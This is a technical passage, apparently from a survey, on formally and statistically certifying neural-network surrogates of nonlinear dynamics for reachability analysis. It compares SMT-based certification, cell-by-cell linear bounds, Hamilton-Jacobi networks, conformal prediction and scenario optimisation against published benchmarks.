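The loop may run out of time before it finds a valid network. On Exponential, a model with nested exponential and sine terms, a network with ten hidden units reached an error of 0.5 within 300 seconds in only five of ten runs. All ten runs succeeded when the network had two layers of 20 units.

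Abate and colleagues compared their networks with an older method that cuts the region into equal simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and interpolates linearly on each. For a simplified jet engine with two state coordinates, eight simplices gave an error bound of 1.33, while networks averaging nine pieces gave 0.11. With 128 simplices, the bound fell to 0.083, and networks with 61 pieces averaged 0.058. The networks can place their pieces where the equations are most nonlinear. However, part of the difference may come from the general formula used to bound the simplices' error, which is based on second derivatives and may overestimate the actual error.

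### From the network to a flowpipe

Each affine piece of a ReLU network corresponds to a pattern of units that are on or off. Abate and colleagues turn every pattern that occurs in $D$ into one mode of a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between a finite number of continuous laws of motion. In mode $i$, the law is

$$\dot x = A_i x + b_i + d, \qquad \|d\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $A_i$ and $b_i$ follow from the weights and $d$ is a disturbance that can take any value within the certified bound. The automaton changes mode when the state crosses into a neighbouring polyhedron.

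The number of possible patterns doubles with every unit. The jet engine network has 26 units, so it has about 67 million possible patterns, but only eight occur in the region. A tree search finds these eight by fixing one unit at a time and dropping each branch that contains no states. The tool SpaceEx then computes the flowpipe.

| Model | State coordinates | Flow\* | Neural abstraction, total | Time spent on certification |
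|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | safe, 1.3 s | safe, 215 s | 194 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | safe, 62 s | safe, 219 s | 177 s |
| Exponential | 2 | fails, 1,034 s | safe, 308 s | 278 s |
| Water tank | 1 | cannot run | safe, 49 s | 0.001 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | cannot run | safe, 19 s | 0.5 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | cannot run | safe, 59 s | 15 s |

Abate and colleagues describe the method's performance as comparable to that of Flow\*. This is generous for the first two models, since Flow\* is about 165 times faster on the jet engine. The evidence in favor of the method comes from the other four models. dReal takes at least 80% of the running time on the three slowest models, while SpaceEx never takes more than six seconds.

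Even with a certified $\varepsilon$, error accumulates over the horizon, and the scalar bounds on it would often be too weak to use. For the jet engine on $[-1, 1]^2$ with $\varepsilon = 0.039$ per second, the equations have a Lipschitz constant of 5.5 in the max norm, so Grönwall's inequality bounds the state error after 1.5 seconds only by about 27, in a region two units wide. Using the one-sided Lipschitz constant of 2.5 instead reduces the bound to 0.65. SpaceEx avoids a single worst-case constant by propagating the disturbance through the local matrices $A_i$.

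### Simpler and richer networks

The activation function determines which tool can analyse the abstraction. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares ReLU networks with two alternatives. Step functions in the last hidden layer make the rate of change constant on each piece of the abstraction, which suits the tool PHAVer. Sigmoid units are smooth and produce a single nonlinear model, which Flow\* can analyse even if the original equations have infinite slopes.

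The table gives averages over ten runs, with flowpipes over one second. The error bounds are sums over the state coordinates.

| Model | Network | Error bound | Modes | Flowpipe time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | piecewise constant | 1.97 | 73 | 16 s | 33 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | piecewise affine | 0.12 | 24 | 4.4 s | 86 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 266 s | 368 s |
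| Water tank, 4 coordinates | piecewise constant | 2.57 | 1.5 | 16 s | 232 s |
| Water tank, 4 coordinates | piecewise affine | 0.80 | 8 | 0.13 s | 21 s |
| Water tank, 4 coordinates | sigmoid | 0.35 | 1 | 30 s | 133 s |

Sigmoid networks have the smallest errors but need far more time for the flowpipe. Piecewise constant networks are quick to build for small models, but their four-dimensional result is poor. In that model, every coordinate's rate of change covers a range of width 1. Using a constant rate at the middle of each range would give an error of 0.5 per coordinate, or 2.0 in total, which is smaller than the trained networks' error. Step functions have zero gradient almost everywhere, so these networks can't be trained by gradient descent. Edwards and colleagues attribute the poor result to the particle swarm search used instead.

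The piecewise affine networks look like the best default. Edwards and colleagues also used them for a water tank with six coordinates, where the bound was 1.30 in total, or about 0.22 per coordinate. Certification took 323 seconds on average and up to 1,619. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), abstraction algorithms in general either spend a long time finding a small abstraction or quickly produce a large one that takes a lot of computation to analyse.

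The reference model can itself be a network. Edwards and colleagues trained a neural differential equation with three hidden layers on data from a two-dimensional system, then abstracted that network. Flow\* took 205 seconds on the original, while the slowest abstraction, which used sigmoids, took 138 seconds including training and certification and had an error bound of 0.20.

### Comparing the two functions cell by cell

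Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, remove the main bottleneck, the solver's reasoning about nonlinear equations. They divide $D$ into boxes, or cells, and replace the equations on each cell with a linear approximation and a bound on what it misses. For a cell with centre $c$,

$$F_{\text{ref}}(x) \in \big(F_{\text{ref}}(c) + J(c)(x - c)\big) \oplus R,$$

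where $J(c)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives at the centre and $R$ is a box that contains the remainder. If $M$ bounds the second derivatives of one component (the spectral norm of its Hessian matrix), the remainder in that component is at most $\tfrac12 M \|x - c\|_2^2$.

For each component $j$, the method then asks whether any $x$ in the cell satisfies one of the inequalities

$$\ell_j(x) + R_j^{\max} - G_j(x) \ge \varepsilon, \qquad G_j(x) - \ell_j(x) - R_j^{\min} \ge \varepsilon,$$

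where $\ell_j$ is the linear approximation. Apart from the ReLU network, everything in them is linear. Marabou 2.0, a network verifier built on the simplex algorithm from linear programming, can decide such questions. If no $x$ satisfies either inequality for any component, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ throughout the cell.

If Marabou returns a state, the method evaluates the equations and the network there. If the error exceeds $\varepsilon$, the state is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise the linear approximation was too crude, and the method halves the cell along one axis and tries both halves. It also splits a cell without calling Marabou if the remainder box is wider than $\varepsilon$.

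For example, suppose the true function is $\sin x$ and, on the cell $[1.0, 1.1]$, the network is a straight line that matches the sine at both ends. On a cell of width $h$, the interpolation error is at most $h^2/8$ times the largest absolute value of the function's second derivative. The sine's second derivative never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the error is at most $0.1^2/8 = 0.00125$.

The cell check confirms this. At the centre, 1.05, the sine is 0.86742 and its slope is 0.49757. The tangent there is above the segment by 0.00107 at the left end and 0.00109 at the right end. The sine curves downwards here, so it lies below its tangent, by at most $\tfrac12 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00125$. The sine minus the segment is therefore between $0.00107 - 0.00125 = -0.00018$ and $0.00109$, and the cell passes with $\varepsilon = 0.00125$.

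Suppose the network consists of many such segments and the method starts with a cell of width 0.8. The remainder can reach $\tfrac12 \times 0.4^2 = 0.08$, which is 64 times too large, even though the network is accurate. Each halving of the cell divides the remainder by four, so three halvings reduce it to 0.00125. If the network were off by 0.01 somewhere, splitting would not help, and the method would find a genuine counterexample.

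The previous section's Lipschitz bound is also sound here, because the equations provide the constant. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) certifies approximate dynamics this way, using a grid of samples and the Lipschitz constants of both the true and approximate functions. But for the sine and a segment, each with a constant of at most 1, a grid spacing of 0.1 requires an allowance of $(1 + 1) \times 0.05 = 0.1$. This is 80 times the Taylor remainder, and halving the spacing only halves the allowance.

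Splitting adapts the cell widths to the equations. For $\sqrt{x}$ with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, a single cell from 0.5 to 1 has a remainder below 0.015, but the cell that touches 0 must be narrower than about 0.007. The remainder stays finite even at 0 because the gap between a concave function and its tangent is largest at an end of the cell, where the program can compute it without a second derivative.

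Since the cells are independent, several processors can work on them at once. Each takes a cell from a shared stack and, if it has to split the cell, puts the two halves back on the stack.

### Dimensions, times and larger networks

Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method with dReal on networks with three layers of 64 units, using an eight-core desktop processor and a one-hour time limit.

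| System | Inputs to the network | $\varepsilon$ | Cell-by-cell method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.165 | 0.35 s | 235 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19 s | over 1 hour |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.25 | 49 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69 s | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | not listed | 95 s | over 1 hour |

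The speed-up on the water tank is about 820-fold. Using eight cores can explain at most a factor of eight, so most of the speed-up comes from avoiding nonlinear arithmetic. The two methods were equally fast on the smallest networks, which had 10 or 12 units and one input.

The spacecraft has five state coordinates and two control inputs. Because the network takes the control inputs separately, the error bound does not depend on the controller. However, the paper lists no error bound for this system, and a loose bound is much easier to certify than a tight one.

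A uniform grid with many points per axis would have too many cells in seven dimensions. To reduce the number of cells, the method treats each component separately and splits first along the axes on which that component depends nonlinearly. In the jet engine, $\dot y = 3x - y$ is linear, so its Taylor remainder is zero and the equation itself never requires a split. But the network's approximation of it can still be nonlinear, and the method eventually splits along the $x$ and $y$ axes too if Marabou has difficulty verifying the bound. The number of cells can still grow exponentially when many coordinates interact nonlinearly.

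Even when a larger network can be certified, another tool may be unable to compute its flowpipe. Abate and colleagues note that verifiers for hybrid automata rarely handle models with more than a hundred modes. A network with 192 ReLU units can have far more. Mathiesen and colleagues do not compute flowpipes from their certified networks. A verifier that propagates sets directly through a ReLU network, without listing its modes, may be better suited to networks of this size.

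In another experiment, the network predicted 50 future states at once from an initial state with two coordinates. The system has an exact solution, so the method could compare every predicted state with the correct one. In 163 seconds, it certified an error of at most 0.1 on 99.03% of the region. It found violations at two initial states near a corner, although the mean squared error on validation data was only 0.002. For initial sets in the certified part, 0.1 is a sound bound on the rollout error, so the finished flowpipe can be inflated by 0.1 without multiplying by any factor of $L$. dReal would have returned a single counterexample and no certified region.

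The largest test compressed a network with 4.2 million parameters, trained on the chaotic Lorenz system, into one with 66,947. A ReLU network has no second derivatives at its kinks, so the method obtained linear bounds on the large network from CROWN, an algorithm that bounds each unit and passes the bounds backwards through the layers. Certifying $\varepsilon = 0.6$ took 89 hours and used 3.5 million cells. Each step covers 0.02 units of time, so even with $L = 1$ the error could reach 30, half the width of the region, after one unit of time (50 steps).

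### Solver tolerance and rounding

No algorithm can decide every question about nonlinear real arithmetic, so dReal works with a tolerance that the user sets. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, explain why the tolerance does not undermine a proof. If dReal reports no counterexample, none exists in the exact problem. If it reports one, the state may only come within the tolerance of violating the bound. With a true maximum error of 0.0999, a bound of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.001, the loop may keep trying to fix violations that do not exist. A slightly larger $\varepsilon$ can prevent this, as can a smaller tolerance, which takes more computing time.

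Rounding is a separate problem because the theorems concern real numbers, while programs usually compute remainders and solve linear programs in floating-point arithmetic, where a sum can come out slightly too small. Mathiesen and colleagues do not discuss this. The effect is probably many orders of magnitude below an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, but a strict proof needs either every operation rounded in the safe direction or a justified margin for rounding error. Rounding inside the network matters less when the network serves only as a model for the verifier.

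### From the reference model to the plant

The certificate proves that every trajectory of the reference model that stays in $D$ is also a trajectory of the surrogate with its disturbance. It does not cover trajectories that leave $D$, and these can be missing from the flowpipe of Abate and colleagues' automaton because every mode is cut off at the edge of $D$. A flowpipe that reaches the edge may therefore be incomplete, so the user has to check that the flowpipe stays clear of the edge before applying the inclusion theorem.

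The gap between the equations and the plant needs its own bound. If the plant's rate of change $F$ differs from the equations by at most $\delta$ on $D$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|F(x) - G(x)\| \le \|F(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\| + \|F_{\text{ref}}(x) - G(x)\| \le \delta + \varepsilon_{\text{cert}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{cert}}$ is the certified error. Abate and colleagues build this into their definition. They fix the total $\varepsilon$ that the flowpipe will use and require the network to stay within $\varepsilon - \delta$ of the equations.

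The value of $\delta$ has to come from measurements or physical knowledge. If it holds only with probability 0.99, the total bound also holds only with that probability, however rigorous the proof about the network. A large $\delta$ also limits the benefit of a better network. For the jet engine, Mathiesen and colleagues certified an error bound of 0.039 for a small network and 0.012 for a large one. With $\delta = 0.1$, the total falls only from 0.139 to 0.112.

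The same caution applies when the reference is a learned model. The bound of 0.6 for the compressed Lorenz network applies to its distance from the larger network. A bound on its error relative to the Lorenz equations would also have to include the larger network's error, which nobody certified.

Both terms must use the same units. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which verifies neural controllers for nonlinear systems, computes the next state as $x + (F_{\text{ref}}(x) + Bu + d)\,\Delta t$, with $d$ from a given set of perturbations, so an error of 0.112 per second becomes 0.0112 per step of 0.1 seconds. If the plant's state changes continuously, this formula is an approximation. For $\dot x = -x$, it gives $0.9x$ after 0.1 seconds, but the exact value is about $0.905x$. The difference, up to 0.005 for $|x| \le 1$, also belongs in the error term.

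### Certifying the reachable set itself

Solanki and colleagues train a network $V_\theta(t, x)$ to represent the reachable set, instead of using a surrogate for the dynamics. As in Gupta and Hwang's method, the set contains the states where the function is zero or negative, and the exact function $V^*$ solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Training a network avoids the exponential growth in computing time of Gupta and Hwang's numerical solver, but it does not guarantee that the network solves the equation everywhere.

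The method therefore certifies the equation's residual, the amount by which the two sides differ when $V_\theta$ takes the place of $V^*$. dReal proves that the residual is at most $\varepsilon_2$ throughout the region and that the network matches the prescribed function at the final time $T$ to within $\varepsilon_1$. Then

$$|V_\theta(t, x) - V^*(t, x)| \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 (T - t).$$

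The set of states where $V_\theta$ is at most the right-hand side contains the true set. Lowering the threshold to the negative of that value gives a set inside the true one, so the method bounds the error from both sides.

The error grows linearly with the horizon, without a Lipschitz constant. But it is an error in the value of $V$, and how far it moves the set's boundary depends on how steep $V$ is. For example, under $\dot x = -x$, the states that reach $x \le 1$ within two seconds are exactly those with $x \le e^2 \approx 7.39$, and $V^* = e^{-2}x - 1$ for $x > 1$. An error of 0.1 in $V$ moves the boundary to about 8.13, a shift of 0.74. The exponential factor reappears in this shift because $V$ gets flatter as the horizon gets longer.

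The published example is a double integrator, a point whose acceleration is the control input. For a network with 16 units, dReal needed 1,367 seconds to certify a total error of 0.30 over one second. It refuted 0.27 in 22 seconds, but after the network was trained further near the counterexample, it certified 0.27 and then 0.243. At 0.219 it found another counterexample, and more training did not help. Verification took about 2.7 hours in total. For scale, raising the threshold of the initial set, the disc $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 0.5$, by 0.243 would increase its radius from 0.71 to 0.86. The 0.243 bound is loose for one of the simplest systems in control theory, so the method is still a proof of concept.

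A safety proof may need a bound on only one side. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) uses a function that is positive at safe states and never exceeds the true safety margin. If the function's residual is nonnegative wherever the function is at least zero, the function cannot decrease along the controlled trajectory, and the system stays safe. The proof therefore depends only on the residual's sign. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) computes sound upper and lower bounds on a grid without a network, with an allowance for the states between grid points.

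Even when the set is certified directly, the proof about $V_\theta$ holds only for the reference model, not for the plant, because the Hamilton-Jacobi equation contains the model's equations of motion. Solanki and colleagues' formulation includes an adversarial disturbance that can incorporate $\delta$, but this bound must then be available before training, because a larger $\delta$ changes the equation that the network must solve.

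## Conformal prediction regions for surrogate error

No solver can certify the surrogate's error without equations for the plant. Conformal prediction can bound this error using only recorded trajectories. It requires no Lipschitz constant and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but its guarantee is statistical.

### Split conformal prediction

The method splits the data into a training set and a calibration set. With $m$ calibration trajectories, the recipe is:

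1. Choose a score that measures how far a trajectory is from the surrogate's prediction, such as the largest position error in metres. Settle on the score and the surrogate before looking at the calibration set.
2. Compute the scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and sort them.
3. For a failure probability $\alpha$, let $r = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold $q$ is the $r$-th smallest score.

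The score of a new trajectory is then at most $q$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.

The proof requires only that the $m+1$ trajectories are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Suppose no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to $m+1$ (largest). It is at most $q$ exactly when its rank is at most $r$, which has probability $r/(m+1) \ge 1-\alpha$. Ties can only raise this probability.

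With $m = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the rank is $r = 1000 \times 0.95 = 950$, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score. With only 19 trajectories, the threshold is the largest score, so the held-out maximum is a special case of this method. With fewer than 19, $r$ is larger than $m$ and no finite threshold guarantees 95% coverage.

Whole trajectories from separate runs are usually exchangeable, unlike successive states of one run, so it makes sense to treat each trajectory as a single data point. The steps within a trajectory can then depend on each other in any way.

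### From an initial state to an inflated flowpipe

Hashemi and colleagues use a surrogate $F$ that takes an initial state and returns a predicted trajectory of $K$ steps, or $nK$ numbers for a state with $n$ coordinates. Because a network that predicts a long trajectory directly is hard to train, they train a one-step network and chain $K$ copies of it. The residuals come from the whole chain, so they already include any growth of early errors.

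Propagating the initial set through the chain as star sets gives the surrogate's flowpipe $\bar X$. A star set is the image of a polytope under an affine map, so an affine layer maps it exactly to another star set. At a ReLU unit whose input can have either sign, the exact method splits the star in two. An approximate method keeps a single star that encloses both cases, which is faster but gives a larger set. Cutting the initial set into pieces makes the exact method faster and the approximate one tighter.

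They then calibrate each of the $nK$ predicted numbers separately. For component $j$, the score is the absolute residual, and the threshold $q_j$ uses a failure probability of $\alpha/(nK)$. The thresholds form a box $E$ with half-width $q_j$ in component $j$ and zero width at step 0. By their theorem, the inflated flowpipe $\bar X \oplus E$ contains a new trajectory with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

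Each residual exceeds its threshold with probability at most $\alpha/(nK)$, so the probability that any of the $nK$ residuals exceeds its threshold is at most $\alpha$. If none does, the true trajectory lies in $F(x_0) \oplus E$. Since $\bar X$ contains $F(x_0)$ for every initial state, the trajectory also lies in $\bar X \oplus E$.

The argument does not require an accurate surrogate, but an inaccurate one has large residuals and therefore produces a wide box. Dividing $\alpha$ among all the components also widens the box. Using a single score for the whole trajectory avoids this division.

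### Cruise control, a quadcopter and Laub-Loomis

Hashemi and colleagues test the method on three simulated systems with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.10. Laub-Loomis is a standard benchmark model of enzyme activity. A component has a finite threshold only if $m + 1 \ge nK/\alpha$. The fourth column of the table applies this condition with $\alpha = 0.01$.

| System | Coordinates × steps | Calibration trajectories | Fewest needed for 99% | Fresh trajectories plotted |
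|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 × 50 = 300 | 40,000 | 29,999 | 100,000 |
| Quadcopter | 12 × 50 = 600 | 40,000 | 59,999 | 100,000 |
| Laub-Loomis | 7 × 200 = 1,400 | 160,000 | 139,999 | 100 |

The cruise-control and Laub-Loomis experiments have only slightly more data than the minimum, so at 99% every threshold is the largest calibration residual of its component. The quadcopter experiment has too little data for 99%, the level stated for its published flowpipe. With its 40,000 trajectories, the theorem supports at most 98.5%. The paper's formula for the minimum calibration size gives about twice the numbers in the table, a size that is sufficient but not necessary.

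The paper reports no measured coverage. For cruise control and the quadcopter, it plots the range of each coordinate over 100,000 fresh trajectories against the flowpipe, without counting how many trajectories stayed inside. For Laub-Loomis, it plots 100 trajectories and a flowpipe that the CORA toolbox computed from the equations.

The first two systems include unbounded Gaussian noise, so no bounded flowpipe could be sound for them. The Laub-Loomis system has no noise, and only its initial state is random.

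### Which initial states the guarantee covers

Set propagation covers every initial state of the surrogate, but the error box has only a statistical guarantee, which applies to an initial state drawn at random from the distribution that produced the calibration data. Adding the box to the surrogate's reachable set therefore gives a statistical guarantee for the plant that is no stronger than the box's.

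The coverage guarantee also allows failures to concentrate in one place. Suppose the initial state is uniform on $[0, 1]$ and the surrogate is so wrong for starts above 0.96 that trajectories from there always leave the flowpipe. These starts make up only 4% of draws, so a 95% guarantee still holds. But a robot that starts every run from a charging dock at 0.98 would leave the flowpipe every time.

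The theorem's coverage is marginal, meaning it averages over initial states. For a set of initial states with probability $p$, it implies a failure probability of at most $\alpha/p$. If $\alpha = 0.01$, a tenth of the initial distribution can have a failure rate of up to 10%, and a hundredth can fail every time.

*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) defines a stronger property, conditional validity, as coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ on every subset of positive probability. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) notes that exact conditional validity is unattainable for continuous outcomes without further assumptions. An engineer can still get this coverage in a few regions chosen in advance, such as the area around the dock, by calibrating each on its own trajectories, but each region then needs a full calibration set.

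The guarantee also applies only to the distribution of initial states and disturbances in the calibration data. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses a robust form of conformal inference for cases where that distribution changes.

### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The 95% coverage in the example with 999 scores is also an average over calibration sets. If a calibration set happens to contain too few difficult trajectories, its threshold is too low for all later runs.

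The size of this effect can be calculated exactly. If the scores have a continuous distribution, then for each score, the probability that a new score is no larger is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage of the threshold is therefore the $r$-th smallest of $m$ uniform draws, which has a Beta distribution with parameters $r$ and $m+1-r$, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

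For $m = 999$ and a 95% target, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 0.7 percentage points, and 95% of calibration sets give coverage between about 93.6% and 96.3%. For $m = 99$, the standard deviation is 2.2 points and the range is about 90% to 98%. In either case, a little under half of calibration sets give coverage below 95%.

General inequalities give weaker coverage guarantees than the Beta distribution. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) cites a Hoeffding bound by Vladimir Vovk. For $m = 999$, a bound of this type guarantees about 91.1% coverage with 95% confidence, compared with 93.8% from the Beta distribution.

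Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) also contains a sharper result, based on the binomial distribution, for correcting the threshold by choosing a higher-ranked score, which makes a coverage shortfall less likely. With 999 scores, taking the 961st instead of the 950th gives at least 95% coverage for at least 95% of calibration sets.

### Adding confidence with Learn Then Test

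*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* obtains this kind of two-level guarantee for reachable sets. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": the failure rate is at most $\alpha$, with confidence $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. The paper uses a calibration procedure called Learn Then Test, which works as follows:

1. Start with a very large threshold, and take as the hypothesis that more than a share $\alpha$ of new trajectories would exceed it.
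2. Count the calibration scores above the threshold. Compute a p-value, the probability of so few exceedances if the true share were exactly $\alpha$.
3. If the p-value is at most $\delta$, reject the hypothesis, accept the threshold and try a slightly smaller one. Otherwise stop and keep the last accepted threshold.

With 999 scores and $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, the p-value is 0.044 when 38 scores exceed the threshold and 0.061 when 39 do. The procedure therefore stops at the 961st score, the same one as before. Testing many thresholds doesn't increase the risk of accepting an invalid one, because the order is fixed. To accept any invalid threshold, the procedure must accept the first invalid one it reaches, which has probability at most $\delta$.

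For reachability, the method calibrates a separate threshold for the one-step residuals at each step of the trajectory, and inflates the reachable set by that threshold before propagating it to the next step. Each of the $N$ thresholds is allowed a probability of $\delta/N$ of being invalid and, if valid, is exceeded by a new trajectory with probability at most $\alpha/N$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the thresholds are valid, and a new trajectory then exceeds at least one of them with probability at most $\alpha$. If it exceeds none, it stays inside the reachable sets by the usual induction. The binomial p-value requires independent trajectories from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

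The surrogates in the paper are linear or locally affine models instead of neural networks, but the same calibration argument applies to both. The main experiments use 4,800 calibration trajectories of five steps and 10,000 test trajectories, with $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$. On a linear system with five coordinates and a nonlinear one with two, the sets contained 100% of the test trajectories. Ordinary split conformal prediction also reached 100% with smaller sets. The added confidence increased the final volume by 14% for the linear system with Gaussian noise, by 41% with heavy-tailed noise, and by 7% for the nonlinear system.

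Full coverage at a 95% target shows that the sets are loose, because the recursion allows for the worst permitted error at every step. The paper therefore also checks the thresholds separately from the sets, by counting the test trajectories whose residuals stay below them. It repeats this for 1,000 random splits of 1,200 trajectories into 200 for training and 1,000 for calibration.

| Source of the thresholds | Mean coverage | Lowest coverage | Divisions below 95% |
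|---|---|---|---|
| Learn Then Test | 98.6% | 97.8% | 0% |
| Split conformal prediction | 95.5% | 94.2% | 6.5% |
| Largest training residual | 97.4% | 92.5% | 2.7% |

The means match the theory. With these settings, nine residuals exceed each step's threshold under split conformal prediction, compared with two under Learn Then Test.

The failure rates are harder to interpret because the 1,000 calibration sets are not independent. They are all drawn from the same 1,200 trajectories, so any two share at least 800, and their coverage varies less than it would with fresh data. If the errors at the five steps are independent, the coverage of split conformal prediction would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across fresh calibration sets, instead of the reported 0.35, and around 40% of those sets would give coverage below 95%. The experiment therefore understates the problem that Learn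 Then Test solves. Learn Then Test's 0% failure rate is also weak evidence about fresh data, so the proof is a better reason to trust the method.

The choice of score can matter far more than the added confidence. When the noise in one coordinate was 20 times as large as in the others, a single threshold for all coordinates gave a final volume of 136. Dividing each residual by its typical size in the training data reduced the volume to 0.041. Using a separate threshold for each coordinate reduced it to 0.026, but raised the minimum number of calibration trajectories from 459 to 3,105.

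### The same threshold from scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation, a method from control theory, replaces a constraint on all uncertain outcomes with one constraint per sampled outcome. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) shows that split conformal prediction is a special case of this method with a single variable, $q$. The problem is to minimise $q$ subject to $s_i \le q$ for every calibration score $s_i$, except $k$ that the user may discard.

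When the $k$ largest scores are discarded, the solution is the largest remaining score. This is the conformal threshold if $k = \lfloor (m+1)\alpha \rfloor - 1$, where the brackets mean rounding down. For $m = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the 49 largest scores are discarded and the threshold is the 950th smallest score.

The guarantees match as well. For one variable, scenario theory bounds the probability that the failure rate exceeds a value $v$ by

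$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} v^i (1-v)^{m-i}.$$

This is the probability of at most $k$ failures in $m$ independent trials, which equals the corresponding tail of the Beta distribution. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, also recover the marginal guarantee. In their setting, the expected failure rate with $d$ variables is at most $(k+d)/(m+1)$, which is 5% for $k = 49$ and $d = 1$. In the other direction, they derive a known bound for scenario programs from conformal prediction. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends that result to programs with discarded samples, and describes the value of doing so as mainly interpretive.

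Comparisons between conformal prediction and scenario optimisation can mislead if the two methods are used to provide different guarantees. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) adjusts an ellipsoid with a volume of about 19.5 around the reachable states of an oscillator, using 1,047 samples and $\alpha = 0.05$. Conformal prediction reduces the volume by 3.2 and scenario optimisation by only 0.2. But the conformal threshold is set for 95% coverage on average and leaves out 51 samples, while the scenario threshold leaves out only six because it has to hold with confidence $1 - 10^{-9}$.

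Dietrich and colleagues also find a mistake in how Lin and Bansal apply conformal prediction. Lin and Bansal start with a set of supposedly safe states that a neural network has learned. They sample states from it, simulate each one and count the unsafe ones. For three cars avoiding one another, 731 of 3,684,118 samples were unsafe, and they conclude with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. In their conformal argument, they set $\alpha$ from the count of 731, which is invalid because $\alpha$ has to be chosen before seeing the data.

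Dietrich and colleagues repair the argument by making it hold for every possible count at once, which weakens the result. In their tests with 1,500 samples, the guaranteed bound on the failure rate is 2.80%, compared with 2.26% from the holdout method, which fixes the set first and then computes a binomial confidence limit from the observed failures. Lin and Bansal's formula is the same as the holdout formula, so their 99.979% figure is valid despite the flawed conformal argument for it.

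The holdout method would also work for the flowpipes of Hashemi and colleagues, who had already simulated 100,000 fresh trajectories for two of their systems. If none of these trajectories left the flowpipe, the failure rate would be at most 0.003% with 95% confidence. This bound is much tighter than the theorem's 1%, and it doesn't require dividing $\alpha$ among components.

### Calibrating a set without a surrogate

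If calibration provides the whole guarantee, the same data could calibrate any set, and the surrogate and set propagation may seem unnecessary. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (2021) estimates reachable sets without either. It samples states $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that the system reaches at one chosen time. Let $v(x)$ be the vector of all monomials up to degree $d$, such as $1$, $x_1$ and $x_1 x_2$ for the coordinates of $x$, and let $M$ be the average of $v(x_i)v(x_i)^\top$ over the samples. The polynomial

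$$p(x) = v(x)^\top M^{-1} v(x)$$

tends to be small where the samples are dense and large elsewhere. The estimated reachable set consists of all $x$ with $p(x) \le q$. For degree 1 it is an ellipsoid, and higher degrees can follow bent or disconnected shapes.

The original method sets $q$ to the largest value $p$ takes on the samples used to fit it. Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023), in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, doubt the proof of the method's guarantee because the proof appears to ignore that the same samples determine both $p$ and $q$. They instead fit $p$ to one part of the data and calibrate $q$ on the rest.

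The split also reduces the amount of data needed. For two coordinates, degree 10, and 95% coverage with 99% confidence, the original theorem requires about 155,000 samples. If $q$ is the largest value in a separate calibration set, 90 samples beyond those used for fitting are enough for any degree. Setting $q$ to a lower-ranked value makes the set robust to outliers. Tebjou and colleagues also propose a variant that updates the polynomial for each candidate point and needs no separate calibration set.

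These sets have the same kind of guarantee as the inflated flowpipe, so the objection is right about the probability. But the surrogate adds information about the set's shape and where each trajectory goes.

The shape of the prediction region matters most over many steps. Tebjou and colleagues treat a single time step. The whole cruise-control trajectory has 300 predicted numbers, so a polynomial of degree 2 would have 45,451 monomials, and $M$ would be invertible only with at least that many samples. Fitting a separate polynomial at each step is easier, but the failure probability then has to be divided among the steps. A surrogate can learn to predict each state from the previous one, and set propagation can then use it to compute a flowpipe over all the steps.

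The flowpipe may not be tighter, because star sets can add slack and the error box enlarges the flowpipe in every direction, even where the surrogate's reachable set already extends past the plant's. One could avoid some of this slack by calibrating on how far trajectories lie outside the surrogate's flowpipe instead of how far they are from the surrogate's predictions.

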